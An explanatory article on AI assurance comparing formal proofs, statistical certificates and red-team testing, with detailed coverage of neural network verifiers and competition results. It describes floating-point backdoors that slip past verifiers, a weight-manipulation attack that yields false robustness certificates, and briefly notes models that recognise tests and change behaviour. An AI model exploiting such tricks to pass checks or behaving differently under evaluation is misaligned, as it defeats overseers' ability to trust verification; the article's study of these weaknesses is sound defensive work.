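# Proofs, statistical certificates and red-team tests: what each can establish about an AI system

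## What an assurance claim says, and the three kinds of evidence for it

Assurance is the engineering practice of giving people good reasons to believe what a system's makers claim about it. The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. Aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers set out those grounds in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

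A safety case has a claim, which is a true-or-false statement about the system, and evidence, such as test results or a mathematical proof. It also needs an argument that connects them, because the evidence comes from particular conditions and the claim is about the system in use. People tend to skip the argument, but without it, claims and evidence "create the appearance of assurance", in the words of *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), when nobody has checked that the evidence supports the claim.

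That inference is harder for learned systems, such as chatbots and image classifiers, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), older safety cases relied on a precise specification (a statement of what the system must or must not do) and on components that behave predictably. Developers of generative models discover much of what a model can do only after training it. To show that such a system is safe, they can offer a proof that a property always holds, a statistical bound computed from a sample, or a test in which people or programs search for failures. These establish different things, and a reader who mistakes one for another can badly misjudge a system.

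### One filter, three claims

Suppose a company puts a filter in front of its chatbot. The filter is a smaller learned system that reads each request and either lets it through or flags it as dangerous (a request for help building a weapon, for example). The failure that matters here is a miss, which is a dangerous request that the filter lets through. A customer asks how good the filter is, and the company might give any of the answers below. All the numbers are invented.

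| Name | The company's wording | Logical form |
|---|---|---|
| Universal claim | The filter flags every request in region S, which contains 200 listed dangerous requests and every rewording of them from a fixed list of synonyms. | For all x in S, the property holds. |
| Rate claim | With 95% confidence, the filter misses at most 0.1% of dangerous requests like last month's. | With confidence 1−δ over the drawn sample, the failure rate under distribution D is at most ε. |
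| Search report | Testers searched for two weeks and found three misses. | k failures in n attempts. |

The "for all" claim is false if the filter fails to flag even one rewording in S, however unlikely anyone is to type it. If the synonym list offers two alternatives for each word, a single twenty-word request has 3²⁰ versions, or about 3.5 billion. A proof therefore has to cover all of S at once, which a program called a network verifier does by analyzing the arithmetic inside the filter. The proof gives no information about requests outside S, so the filter may or may not flag a dangerous request that is neither on the list nor a permitted rewording of something on it.

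Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) explains why a system should be correct even on billions of inputs that nobody will ever send. His university had installed a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years, and the machine would perform practically none of them in its lifetime. Its users still needed every one to be right, because they could not know in advance which few they would ask for. Testing a sample would miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra therefore concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...".

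People often quote Dijkstra's remark without its condition, which is that the tester treats the mechanism as a black box. He proposed reasoning from the mechanism's structure instead. A later essay on the remark, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that when a function has only finitely many inputs, testing all of them does prove it correct. More important for AI, the remark is about universal claims. A buyer who can accept one miss in a thousand needs only a weaker claim, which a random sample can support.

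### What ε and δ measure

In the rate claim, D is the source of the requests, here the dangerous requests that reached the company last month. The number ε, here 0.001, bounds how often the filter fails on requests from that source. To produce this bound, the company draws some of last month's dangerous requests at random, runs the filter on them, counts the misses and calculates an upper limit on the miss rate. By chance, the sample may contain so few of the requests the filter gets wrong that the calculated limit is below the true miss rate. The number δ, here 0.05, bounds the probability of this error.

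If a hundred teams each drew their own sample and ran the same calculation, on average at least 95 would report a true limit. The others, up to five, would have drawn samples with unusually few misses and would report a limit that is too low. This is what "95% confidence" means, and it is different from a 5% failure rate. If 10,000 dangerous requests arrive in a month, the rate claim allows about ten misses, whereas a 5% failure rate would allow five hundred. To claim 99% confidence instead, the company would need a larger sample, or a larger ε from the sample it has, and the filter itself would be no better. If the company's sample was one of those that give too low a limit, the true miss rate is above 0.1%, and the claim does not limit how far above.

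ε can also mislead because it is an average over D. A filter that misses every dangerous request in one rare dialect and catches all the others still meets the 0.1% bound, as long as that dialect accounts for no more than a thousandth of the dangerous requests. Anyone who discovers the weakness can then get through every time, because attackers choose their requests rather than drawing them at random from last month's. Some statistical methods, such as conformal prediction, attach their guarantee to individual predictions, but they also work with averages over a source of cases.

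### What a search can settle

The company's search report gives the length of the search but not the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a rate, so suppose that the testers made 4,000. Three misses in 4,000 attempts is 0.075%, but this figure is not strong support for the rate claim. The testers were doing red-team testing, a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system misbehave. They chose each attempt in the hope that it would succeed, so the 0.075% depends on their skill and patience as well as on the quality of the filter. The share of misses might be smaller in ordinary traffic, or much larger with a better attacker.

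The testers do have three counterexamples, concrete inputs on which the filter violates its specification. Anyone with access to the filter can replay them, and the finding that it fails on at least these three inputs carries no δ. How much more a search can support is harder to determine, though Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that one can calculate the limit.

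The company's three statements can all be true at once. The misses may lie outside S, on kinds of request too rare to push the rate above 0.1%. But if one of the misses is a permitted rewording of a listed request, the universal claim is false of the filter that the testers attacked. In that case, either the proof contains an error or it was about something else, such as an earlier version of the filter.

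### How researchers sort the guarantees, and where the sorting fails

In February 2025, researchers in formal verification, control, machine learning and language processing met in Philadelphia for a US National Science Foundation workshop on safe AI. Their report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), makes a similar division to the one above, with one addition.

Worst-case guarantees come from formal verification and correspond to the universal claim. The participants judged them strong but hard to obtain, because the tools work poorly on large systems and need assumptions about the environment. They classed any result that a property holds with a certain probability as a probabilistic guarantee, whether the result comes from calculation or sampling. Confidence intervals can strengthen it. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems, but they can miss rare events and depend on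 assumptions about where inputs come from. Testing and falsification offer no formal guarantee, and the participants complained that the field still lacks adequate measures of how thoroughly tests cover a neural network. But they called such work crucial. Falsification tools, which use techniques from formal methods to guide a search, can find rare scenarios that lead to critical violations.

The addition is runtime assurance, which is software that watches the deployed system and checks each run against the specification, or blocks what breaks it. The filter in the example is a guardrail of this kind for the chatbot. The weakness of runtime assurance is that nobody has the right answer to compare with when the decision is made. It doesn't fit neatly with the other categories because it is partly a safeguard and only partly a source of evidence, and somebody still has to show that the monitor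 works.

Szyller (2026), in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad*, a talk at Aalto University in Finland, instead arranges guarantees along a line from "we tested it", through "holds with probability", to "provably holds", and wants machine learning to move towards the last. The line is useful, but it doesn't distinguish whether the conclusion is about a probability from whether the method that reached it relied on chance, and either can be true without the other.

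A deterministic calculation can bound a probability. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) show this in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* for a neural network whose inputs carry random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. They divide the space of inputs into boxes. For each box, a verifier tries to prove either that every point inside leads to a safe output or that every point leads to an unsafe one. A standard formula gives the probability that an input lands in the box. The probabilities of the safe boxes add up to a lower bound on the chance of safe behaviour, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. They keep dividing the boxes that the verifier cannot settle until what remains is small enough to leave unsettled.

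The method draws random samples only to choose where to cut, so an unlucky draw can widen the gap between the bounds but cannot make either bound false. For one small network from ACAS Xu, a benchmark built around collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft, Li and colleagues put the probability of meeting a safety property between 0.9847 and 1. That interval has no confidence level attached, but it does depend on the noise following the assumed Gaussian distribution. A correct interval can also be so wide that it is nearly useless. On one test of a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the bounds were 0.65 apart. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) compute bounds of the same type and prove that their algorithm is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved.

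Crossing in the other direction, a random procedure can certify a worst-case property. The best-known example is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Take an image x and an ordinary classifier. Add Gaussian noise of spread σ to many copies of the image, classify each copy, and answer with the most common class. This majority vote is a new, "smoothed" classifier. If the winning class has probability at least p_A under the noise, and every other class has probability at most p_B, then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change to the image smaller than

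R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve and R measures the total size of the change across all pixels. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius R is about 0.58.

The theorem is a "for all" statement that holds with certainty, but it depends on p_A, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated p_A from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with the error probability, α, set at 0.001. The finished certificate therefore puts the "for all" statement inside a probability statement: with probability at least 99.9%, the answer stays the same for all changes smaller than R. The 99.9% refers to the noise that the procedure generates, so a smoothing certificate, unlike the filter's rate claim, needs no assumption about which images users will send.

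In the same experiment, the smoothed classifier was correct and certifiably stable at radius 0.5 on 49% of a sample of 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. On the other 51% it was wrong, abstained or was certified only at a smaller radius. The 99.9% confidence level applies to whether an issued certificate is true, not to how many images receive one. Szyller classes randomised smoothing as "empirical" and adds that it is not very good anyway. The theorem is evidence against that classification, but the results give some support to the second criticism, since the share fell to 12% at radius 3.0.

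### Questions to put to any claim

Readers therefore learn little from a word like "certified" or "verified" and have to look at the claim itself. Under the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition, a claim specifies a property, limits on its value, the uncertainty about those limits, and the period and conditions in which the claim applies. For an AI system, these elements can be put as a few questions.

- Which property? "Dangerous" has no formula, and the workshop participants noted that properties to do with meaning typically lack one. The claims about the filter are really about a particular list of requests, or about the judgement of whoever labelled last month's. If the list leaves out a kind of harm, a flawless proof leaves it out too.
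- Which inputs? The answer may be a region, a source of cases or whatever the testers thought of trying. "Requests like last month's" needs pinning down: all customers, or only those writing in English?
- Which assumptions? The rate claim needs a random draw. The ACAS Xu interval needs Gaussian noise. A proof about a network needs the mathematical description of that network to match the software that actually runs.
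- Which version of the system? Many applications depend on a model that another company maintains, and Lee and colleagues warn that updates may arrive outside the application owner's control. Evidence about the March filter does not automatically carry over to April's.
- Who or what checked it? A small, trusted program can recheck a machine-checked proof step by step, whoever wrote it. An outsider can redo the arithmetic of a statistical bound but may have to take the randomness of the draw on trust. With a search report, an outsider can replay the misses and has a much harder time judging how well the testers looked.

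Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions under which the evidence was gathered and the conditions of use. If people begin to phrase dangerous requests in ways that were rare last month, the 0.1% bound may no longer hold, even though the company calculated it correctly.

A system is goal-aligned if it pursues what its designers or users intend, including in new situations. This goes beyond behaving as intended. According to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), current research in practice covers only behavior, because scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have.

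The company's three claims are all about which requests the filter flags, not about its goals. That may be enough for a filter, but the difference between behaviour and goals matters for a more capable system. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a model may behave well in a test because it is being tested.

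## Proving that a neural network stays within limits on a set of inputs

A network verifier can prove that a network's output has a given property for every input in a given region. The user must first specify the property, the region and the network, including its exact weights (the numbers that training produced). For an image classifier, the region might be every picture that can be made by changing each pixel of a given stop sign photograph by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, and the property might be that "stop sign" gets the highest score.

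The verifier then calculates limits on the network's outputs across the region. It gives one of three answers, which *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) lists as "verified", "counterexample" and "unknown". If the verifier is sound, the first two are always correct, while "unknown" gives no information about the network. A verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless, so researchers also ask whether a verifier is complete, meaning that it proves every true property given enough time.

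### A network small enough to check by hand

Most verifiers assume networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Two of them make a tiny network:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1 and the property is y ≤ 1.5. The property is true because y is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. A verifier has to prove the property without relying on the fact that y is the absolute value of x.

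The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates lower and upper limits for each neuron's output, layer by layer. The two neurons receive x and −x, which both lie in [−1, 1], so each neuron's output lies in [0, 1]. Adding these limits puts y in [0, 2]. Since 2 is greater than 1.5, the proof fails. There is no counterexample either, because no input violates the property, so the answer is "unknown".

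These limits are correct but loose. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but the interval calculation ignores the fact that the two neurons share an input. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls this the dependency problem and notes that it can greatly inflate the limits for complex functions.

One remedy is to split the region at x = 0. If x is in [−1, 0], the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs a value in [0, 1], so y is in [0, 1]. If x is in [0, 1], the first neuron outputs a value in [0, 1] and the second outputs 0, so y is again in [0, 1]. The two halves cover the whole region, so this proves that y ≤ 1.5 for every input in it.

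Another remedy is to carry more information than a pair of numbers. The verifier α,β-CROWN, whose developers are mostly at the University of Illinois, bounds each neuron with straight lines. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. When the two lines are added, x cancels:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

This proves the property with no split at all, because the lines preserve the fact that one neuron's input rises as the other's falls.

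The slopes of the lower lines can be chosen. For any a and b between 0 and 1, ax is at or below ReLU(x) and −bx is at or below ReLU(−x), so y ≥ (a − b)x. With a = 1 and b = 0, we only get that y is at least −1. With equal slopes, we get that y is at least 0, which is exact. The α in the tool's name refers to these adjustable slopes. The program tunes them by gradient ascent, improving the bound in small steps, much as developers improve a network during training.

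The straight-line bounds still leave gaps around the neuron's true output. At x = 0, the upper line for ReLU(x) is at 0.5, while the true output is 0. The gap does no harm in this example, but in a deep network each layer starts from the loosened limits of the one before, and the final bound may be too weak to prove anything. α,β-CROWN then uses branch and bound. It picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative and makes a subproblem for each sign, within which that ReLU is exactly a straight line, so the bounds tighten. The β part of the method includes the assumed sign in the bound calculation. The program proves the subproblems it can and splits the others again, until none remains, it finds a counterexample or time runs out.

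Verifiers can also split the input region, as in the example. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, does this for small networks and splits on neurons for larger ones. With either method, the number of cases can grow exponentially. Thirty undecided neurons allow 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations of signs. Good bounds let a verifier discard most combinations without examining them, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

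### What verifiers can prove in practice

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules and results of the latest round. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" and loses 150 for an incorrect answer. The organisers then scale the scores on each benchmark (a set of related problems) so that the best tool gets 100. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks, so the maximum score was 2,400.

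| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

These are seven of the 13 entrants. "Unsupported" covers tools that reported a violation without a valid counterexample.

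The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to the 138 million of VGGNet-16, an image classifier. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, though. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGGNet-16 benchmark, where some regions let only a single pixel vary. It proved 123 of 200 for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, where every pixel could vary slightly. (The transformer is also the design behind today's language models.)

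Verification tools have clearly improved on older problems. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, each property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this usually makes it less accurate. One such classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was right on 83.5% of test images. For 66.0% of test images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the classifier's answer was right and would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 2/255. For networks built to withstand changes of up to 8/255, accuracy was about 58%, and the share of images with such a proof was about 35%.

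These tables count a proof as correct if no other tool refuted it, because the organisers seldom know the true answer in advance. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, finished tenth overall but was credited with proving all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of more conventional image classifiers, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT's method may suit transformers, or some of its 200 proofs may be false. The organisers could not easily tell which, because the transformer benchmark's designers had removed the cases in which a standard attack finds a counterexample. The designers had warned that the benchmark might not expose unsound verifiers.

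That warning appears in the report on the previous round, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN won that year too, against six other tools on 16 main benchmarks. Since the benchmarks changed and the scores are relative, the totals don't measure how much the tools improved. A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second in 2026. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

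### Competitors that do not prove anything

SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, treats the network as a black box. It samples points spread evenly over the region, then uses optimisation to search from the promising ones for the highest and lowest outputs. If the extremes it finds are safe, it reports that the property holds. The true extremes may lie further out, so the developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". NNV, from Vanderbilt University, mostly computes conventional proofs, but for larger networks it also has a method based on conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

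The competition counts "holds" answers from all these methods in one column. In 2025, SobolBox got credit for 1,122 of them, more than PyRAT got for its proofs.

SobolBox had 55 wrong or unsupported answers under the zero-tolerance scoring rule and 437 under a rule that allowed a small tolerance. The organisers published both sets of results because they had found that rounding differences between machines could make the same counterexample violate a property on one machine and narrowly fail to on another. Under zero tolerance, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property when replayed on the evaluation machine. The other rule also accepted counterexamples that came within 0.000001 of violating the property.

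The additional 382 were all "holds" answers, since the number of "holds" answers credited to SobolBox fell by exactly 382, to 740. Some of these properties may hold by a tiny margin, which would make the tolerant rule too harsh. But α,β-CROWN took part in every benchmark and had no wrong answers under either rule, so it cannot have reported a proof for any of the 382. This suggests the figure of 55 makes SobolBox look better than it is.

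The organisers tried a compromise in 2026. A counterexample's input now has to lie exactly inside the region. If its output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it keeps its points, but the near miss doesn't count as evidence that another tool's proof was false. SobolBox had only two wrong answers that year, but it also got credit for far fewer "holds" answers, 204, so the drop in wrong answers is weak evidence that the method became more reliable.

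### How a "proved" result can be false

The verifiers that do aim at proof can also be wrong, and the most common reason is a bug. Two of the competition's benchmarks test directly for bugs. SAT ReLU consists of 100 logic puzzles, written as networks, whose answers the designer knows in advance. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, got 14 wrong, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, got one wrong. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers, the α,β-CROWN team, planted where ordinary attacks rarely find them. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty of 2026 on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT received eight.

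The penalty counts include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples without separating them. Invalid counterexamples are less dangerous because anyone can detect them. Agate's developer, for instance, attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

Even if a verifier has no bugs, its proof may not hold for the deployed network, because the proof assumes exact real-number arithmetic and the deployed network rounds its results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. Subtracting 2²⁴ before adding the 1 gives the right answer even in 32 bits, so the result also depends on the order of operations, which can vary with the processor, the software and how many inputs the machine handles at once.

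Szász and colleagues used these differences to build a backdoor. They added small groups of neurons to a classifier of handwritten digits. These neurons compute sums like the one above, and the result controls a switch that changes the classifier's answers. One version labelled 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running on a graphics processor with the same software throughout, scored 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one at a time.

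They then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on such networks, including β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN. All ten caught the easiest of the backdoors that depend on the order of operations, but missed the hardest of those and the one that depends on precision. The hardest backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so missing it shows a theoretical weakness. The precision backdoor did activate, and it needed only a change of number format.

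These networks were sabotaged, so they don't show how much rounding matters for an ordinary network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined both kinds. Other researchers had formally verified the certifier it studied, which calculates with exact fractions, so neither a coding error nor the certifier's own rounding should make its results wrong. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between the winning class's score and a rival's can shrink as the input changes. If the gap at an image is larger than L × ε, no change of size ε or less can alter the network's answer.

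Murray found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers, but only for image changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size, which are far too small to matter. Murray found none at the sizes people normally certify. Murray then acted as an attacker who controls the weights, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and making the output layer subtract the effect. These alterations almost entirely cancel in exact arithmetic, but the large numbers cause rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The altered classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, of which at least 24 had false certificates. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 classifier, the number was 370, or 7.9% of the certificates.

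Rounding is therefore a serious worry when a supplier benefits from passing the check, but a minor one when the people who trained the network have no reason to cheat. To guard against it, Murray calculates how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere in the region and requires that much extra margin. On most of the models, few certificates are lost as a result. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the Python program that applies it is unverified. Szász and colleagues expect any sound method to need strong assumptions about the machine that runs the network, so an assurance claim based on a proof should name the number format, hardware and software as well as the version of the model.

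A sceptical buyer can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. Most verifiers provide no comparable way to check a "holds" answer, so the buyer has to trust a large program optimised for speed. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a verifier that records its reasoning as a tree. The tree branches wherever the verifier splits the problem into cases, and each branch ends with arithmetic that rules out a violation in that case. A much simpler program can go through the tree and redo the arithmetic.

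The buyer then needs to trust only the checker, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains. That paper also points out a weakness in the early version, whose checker was part of Marabou, the verifier it was supposed to check. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a separate checker, written in a language that lets programmers prove properties of their own code. In *PICID* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues connected Marabou to a standard proof format that an independent checker can read, and obtained valid proofs in the vast majority of their tests. They report that only a handful of verifiers produce proofs.

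One reason is that the proofs can be very large. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), a Marabou proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Better engineering can shrink many proofs, but a method that always produced short ones would show that NP = coNP, a major open question in computer science. Checking a proof also removes only the risk of bugs in the verifier. As *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) acknowledges, the proof still applies to an ideal network that computes exactly, not to the real one, which rounds. The VNN-COMP organisers named mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal in 2025 and again in 2026.

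### Language models and the problem of choosing a region

Language models are much larger than most of the networks in the competition, and harder to bound than other networks of the same size. The two vision transformers had two and three layers, and their designers replaced a standard component to make verification easier. In deeper transformers, approximation errors build up until the bounds are too loose to prove much. But size may not be the hardest obstacle to overcome, since Murray reports that researchers have recently applied Lipschitz-based certification to models with a billion parameters.

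The more basic difficulty is deciding which inputs the property should cover. A stop sign still looks like a stop sign after a small change to every pixel, so "all small changes" is a sensible region for images. Text has no equivalent region, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase with no words in common can mean the same thing. A synonym list, like the one that defined region S for the company's filter, gives a precise region but leaves out nearly all the ways of phrasing a request.

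Researchers have tried drawing the region around numbers that represent the text. In safeNLP, one of the competition's benchmarks, the designers produce variants of a sentence that keep its meaning, either by altering characters or words or by having a language model rephrase it. A model called Sentence-BERT converts each variant into numbers, and the region is the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains them all. A classifier with about 4,000 parameters must give every point in the box the right label, for example that the user is asking whether the chatbot is human. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 of these problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. So 61% of the boxes contained a misclassified point, even though the designers had trained the classifiers to resist attacks inside such boxes. A proof covers only the classifier, not Sentence-BERT, so Sentence-BERT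 might place a new paraphrase outside the box.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to filters like the company's. They trained three filters for toxic text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In each filter, a transformer converts the prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. The filter then converts a weighted sum of those numbers into a score between 0 and 1 and flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

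The researchers ran 10,000 harmful prompts through each filter, drew a box around the resulting representations and calculated the lowest score anywhere inside. Because the final step is a weighted sum, this is easy. For each coordinate i, with weight wᵢ and limits lᵢ and uᵢ, they take whichever end of the box gives the smaller product, and add everything up:

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

where b is a constant. If the score for z_min is above the threshold, the filter flags every point in the box. They tried a single box and also separate boxes around clusters of prompts, with two thresholds for the BERT and GPT-2 filters. Every configuration contained a point that the filter would miss, and Kezins and colleagues concluded that all three filters have "safety holes".

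It is doubtful whether the points this calculation finds correspond to any real prompt. The worst point is a corner of the box, where every coordinate takes its least favourable value at once. Real text may never produce that combination, just as x in the two-neuron network is never both 1 and −1. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot turn such a point back into text.

The researchers defend the finding by checking the scores of the prompts they used to draw the boxes. The lowest was 0.070 for the BERT filter, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, against normal thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. So each filter does miss real prompts that the dataset labels as harmful. But the researchers learned this by running the filters on a list of prompts, which is ordinary testing. These misses also meant that the single-box calculation could have only one outcome, because a box drawn around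 a missed prompt contains a missed point.

Even a successful proof would have established little. When the researchers drew a single box for the Llama filter and tested 100 held-out harmful prompts, only 23 fell inside the box. The method also checks only the final weighted sum and takes the transformer's output as given.

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the same points, and calculated the share of each distribution that the filter would flag at its normal threshold. This was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Like the ACAS Xu interval, these figures depend on an assumed distribution. There is reason to doubt the assumption here, because on 100 real harmful prompts the Llama filter caught all 100 and the BERT filter caught 86.

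For some tasks, researchers can prove how often a model is right across the whole task instead of choosing a region of inputs. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this with one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of K numbers. Running the model on every possible input proves its accuracy, but the number of inputs soon becomes unmanageable. They therefore used mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its output, because someone who knows what a part does can write a proof that covers many inputs together. They found preliminary evidence that more understanding gives shorter proofs, and that a tighter proved bound indicates a more faithful explanation.

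The transformers were far simpler than a language model, with no layer normalisation and no MLPs, the blocks that hold many of an ordinary transformer's parameters. Even so, Gross and colleagues ran into a problem they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation of a network is never exact, and what it leaves out looks like noise. A worst-case proof has to assume the worst about this noise at every step, so the bound quickly becomes weak. Gross and colleagues suggested settling for heuristic guarantees about the typical case, which would mean giving up the claim that the bound holds for every input.

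## Proving properties of the software and the surroundings of a model

Every deployed neural network depends on ordinary software. In the filter example, this software has to receive each request, pass it to the filter, act on the result and protect the network's weights from theft. Programmers write such code as explicit instructions, so they can prove much more about it than about a large network. The company could prove, for instance, that no request reaches the chatbot without going through the filter, but this would not establish which requests the filter flags.

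The usual tool is a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that programmers use one to write a specification for a piece of code and then prove that the code always meets it, even in odd cases nobody thought to test.

### How a proof about a program works

Take a program that copies a message of n bytes into a 16-byte buffer, one byte at a time:

for i = 0, 1, 2, … while i < n: buffer[i] = message[i]

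The specification is that the program never writes outside the buffer, whose positions run from 0 to 15. A tester would try messages of various lengths, while someone writing a proof would look for an invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass through the loop. Here, i is never greater than n, because the loop adds 1 to i only while i is less than n. Every write therefore goes to position n − 1 or lower.

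The remaining step is to show that n − 1 is at most 15, but nothing in the program guarantees this. The proof can't be completed because the program has a bug. A 17-byte message would overwrite whatever is stored after the buffer, and attackers can often use such an overflow to take control of a program. If the programmer adds a line that rejects messages longer than 16 bytes, the bound is guaranteed and the proof covers messages of every length.

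A small, trusted program called the kernel checks the finished proof and accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. This suits language models, which can make thousands of bad attempts at a proof without the kernel accepting any of them.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote a proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof runs to 13 million lines of Lean, far more than a person could review. Besides running the kernel, the researchers confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that the theorem matched the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, the main community library. Both checks are necessary because an added axiom can make any statement provable, and the kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the intended one.

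### What people still have to trust

A checked proof shows that a theorem follows from definitions and axioms. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that a proof's value for real code depends on whether the formal model matches the code and whether the specification expresses what people want, neither of which the checker can verify. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but their examples are hard to dismiss.

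One example concerns Etcd, a database shared by several computers, which use a method called Raft to agree on the order of events. When the SysMoBench benchmark team asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd's version of Raft, Claude returned more or less the model printed in the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but reflected little of how Etcd works. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code.

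Errors in the specification can also go unnoticed. Researchers gave an AI translator a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the "if" part is never true, and the false statement becomes provable because there is no case in which it could fail. A software specification can be empty in the same way, for example if it requires safety only under a condition that never holds. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of the Lean statements an AI agent produced compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

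*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. It also shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. This mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to know whether the written argument works, but a software buyer rarely has a written argument to defend and can accept any valid proof of the right theorem. The general result also doesn't prevent people from reading a particular specification carefully.

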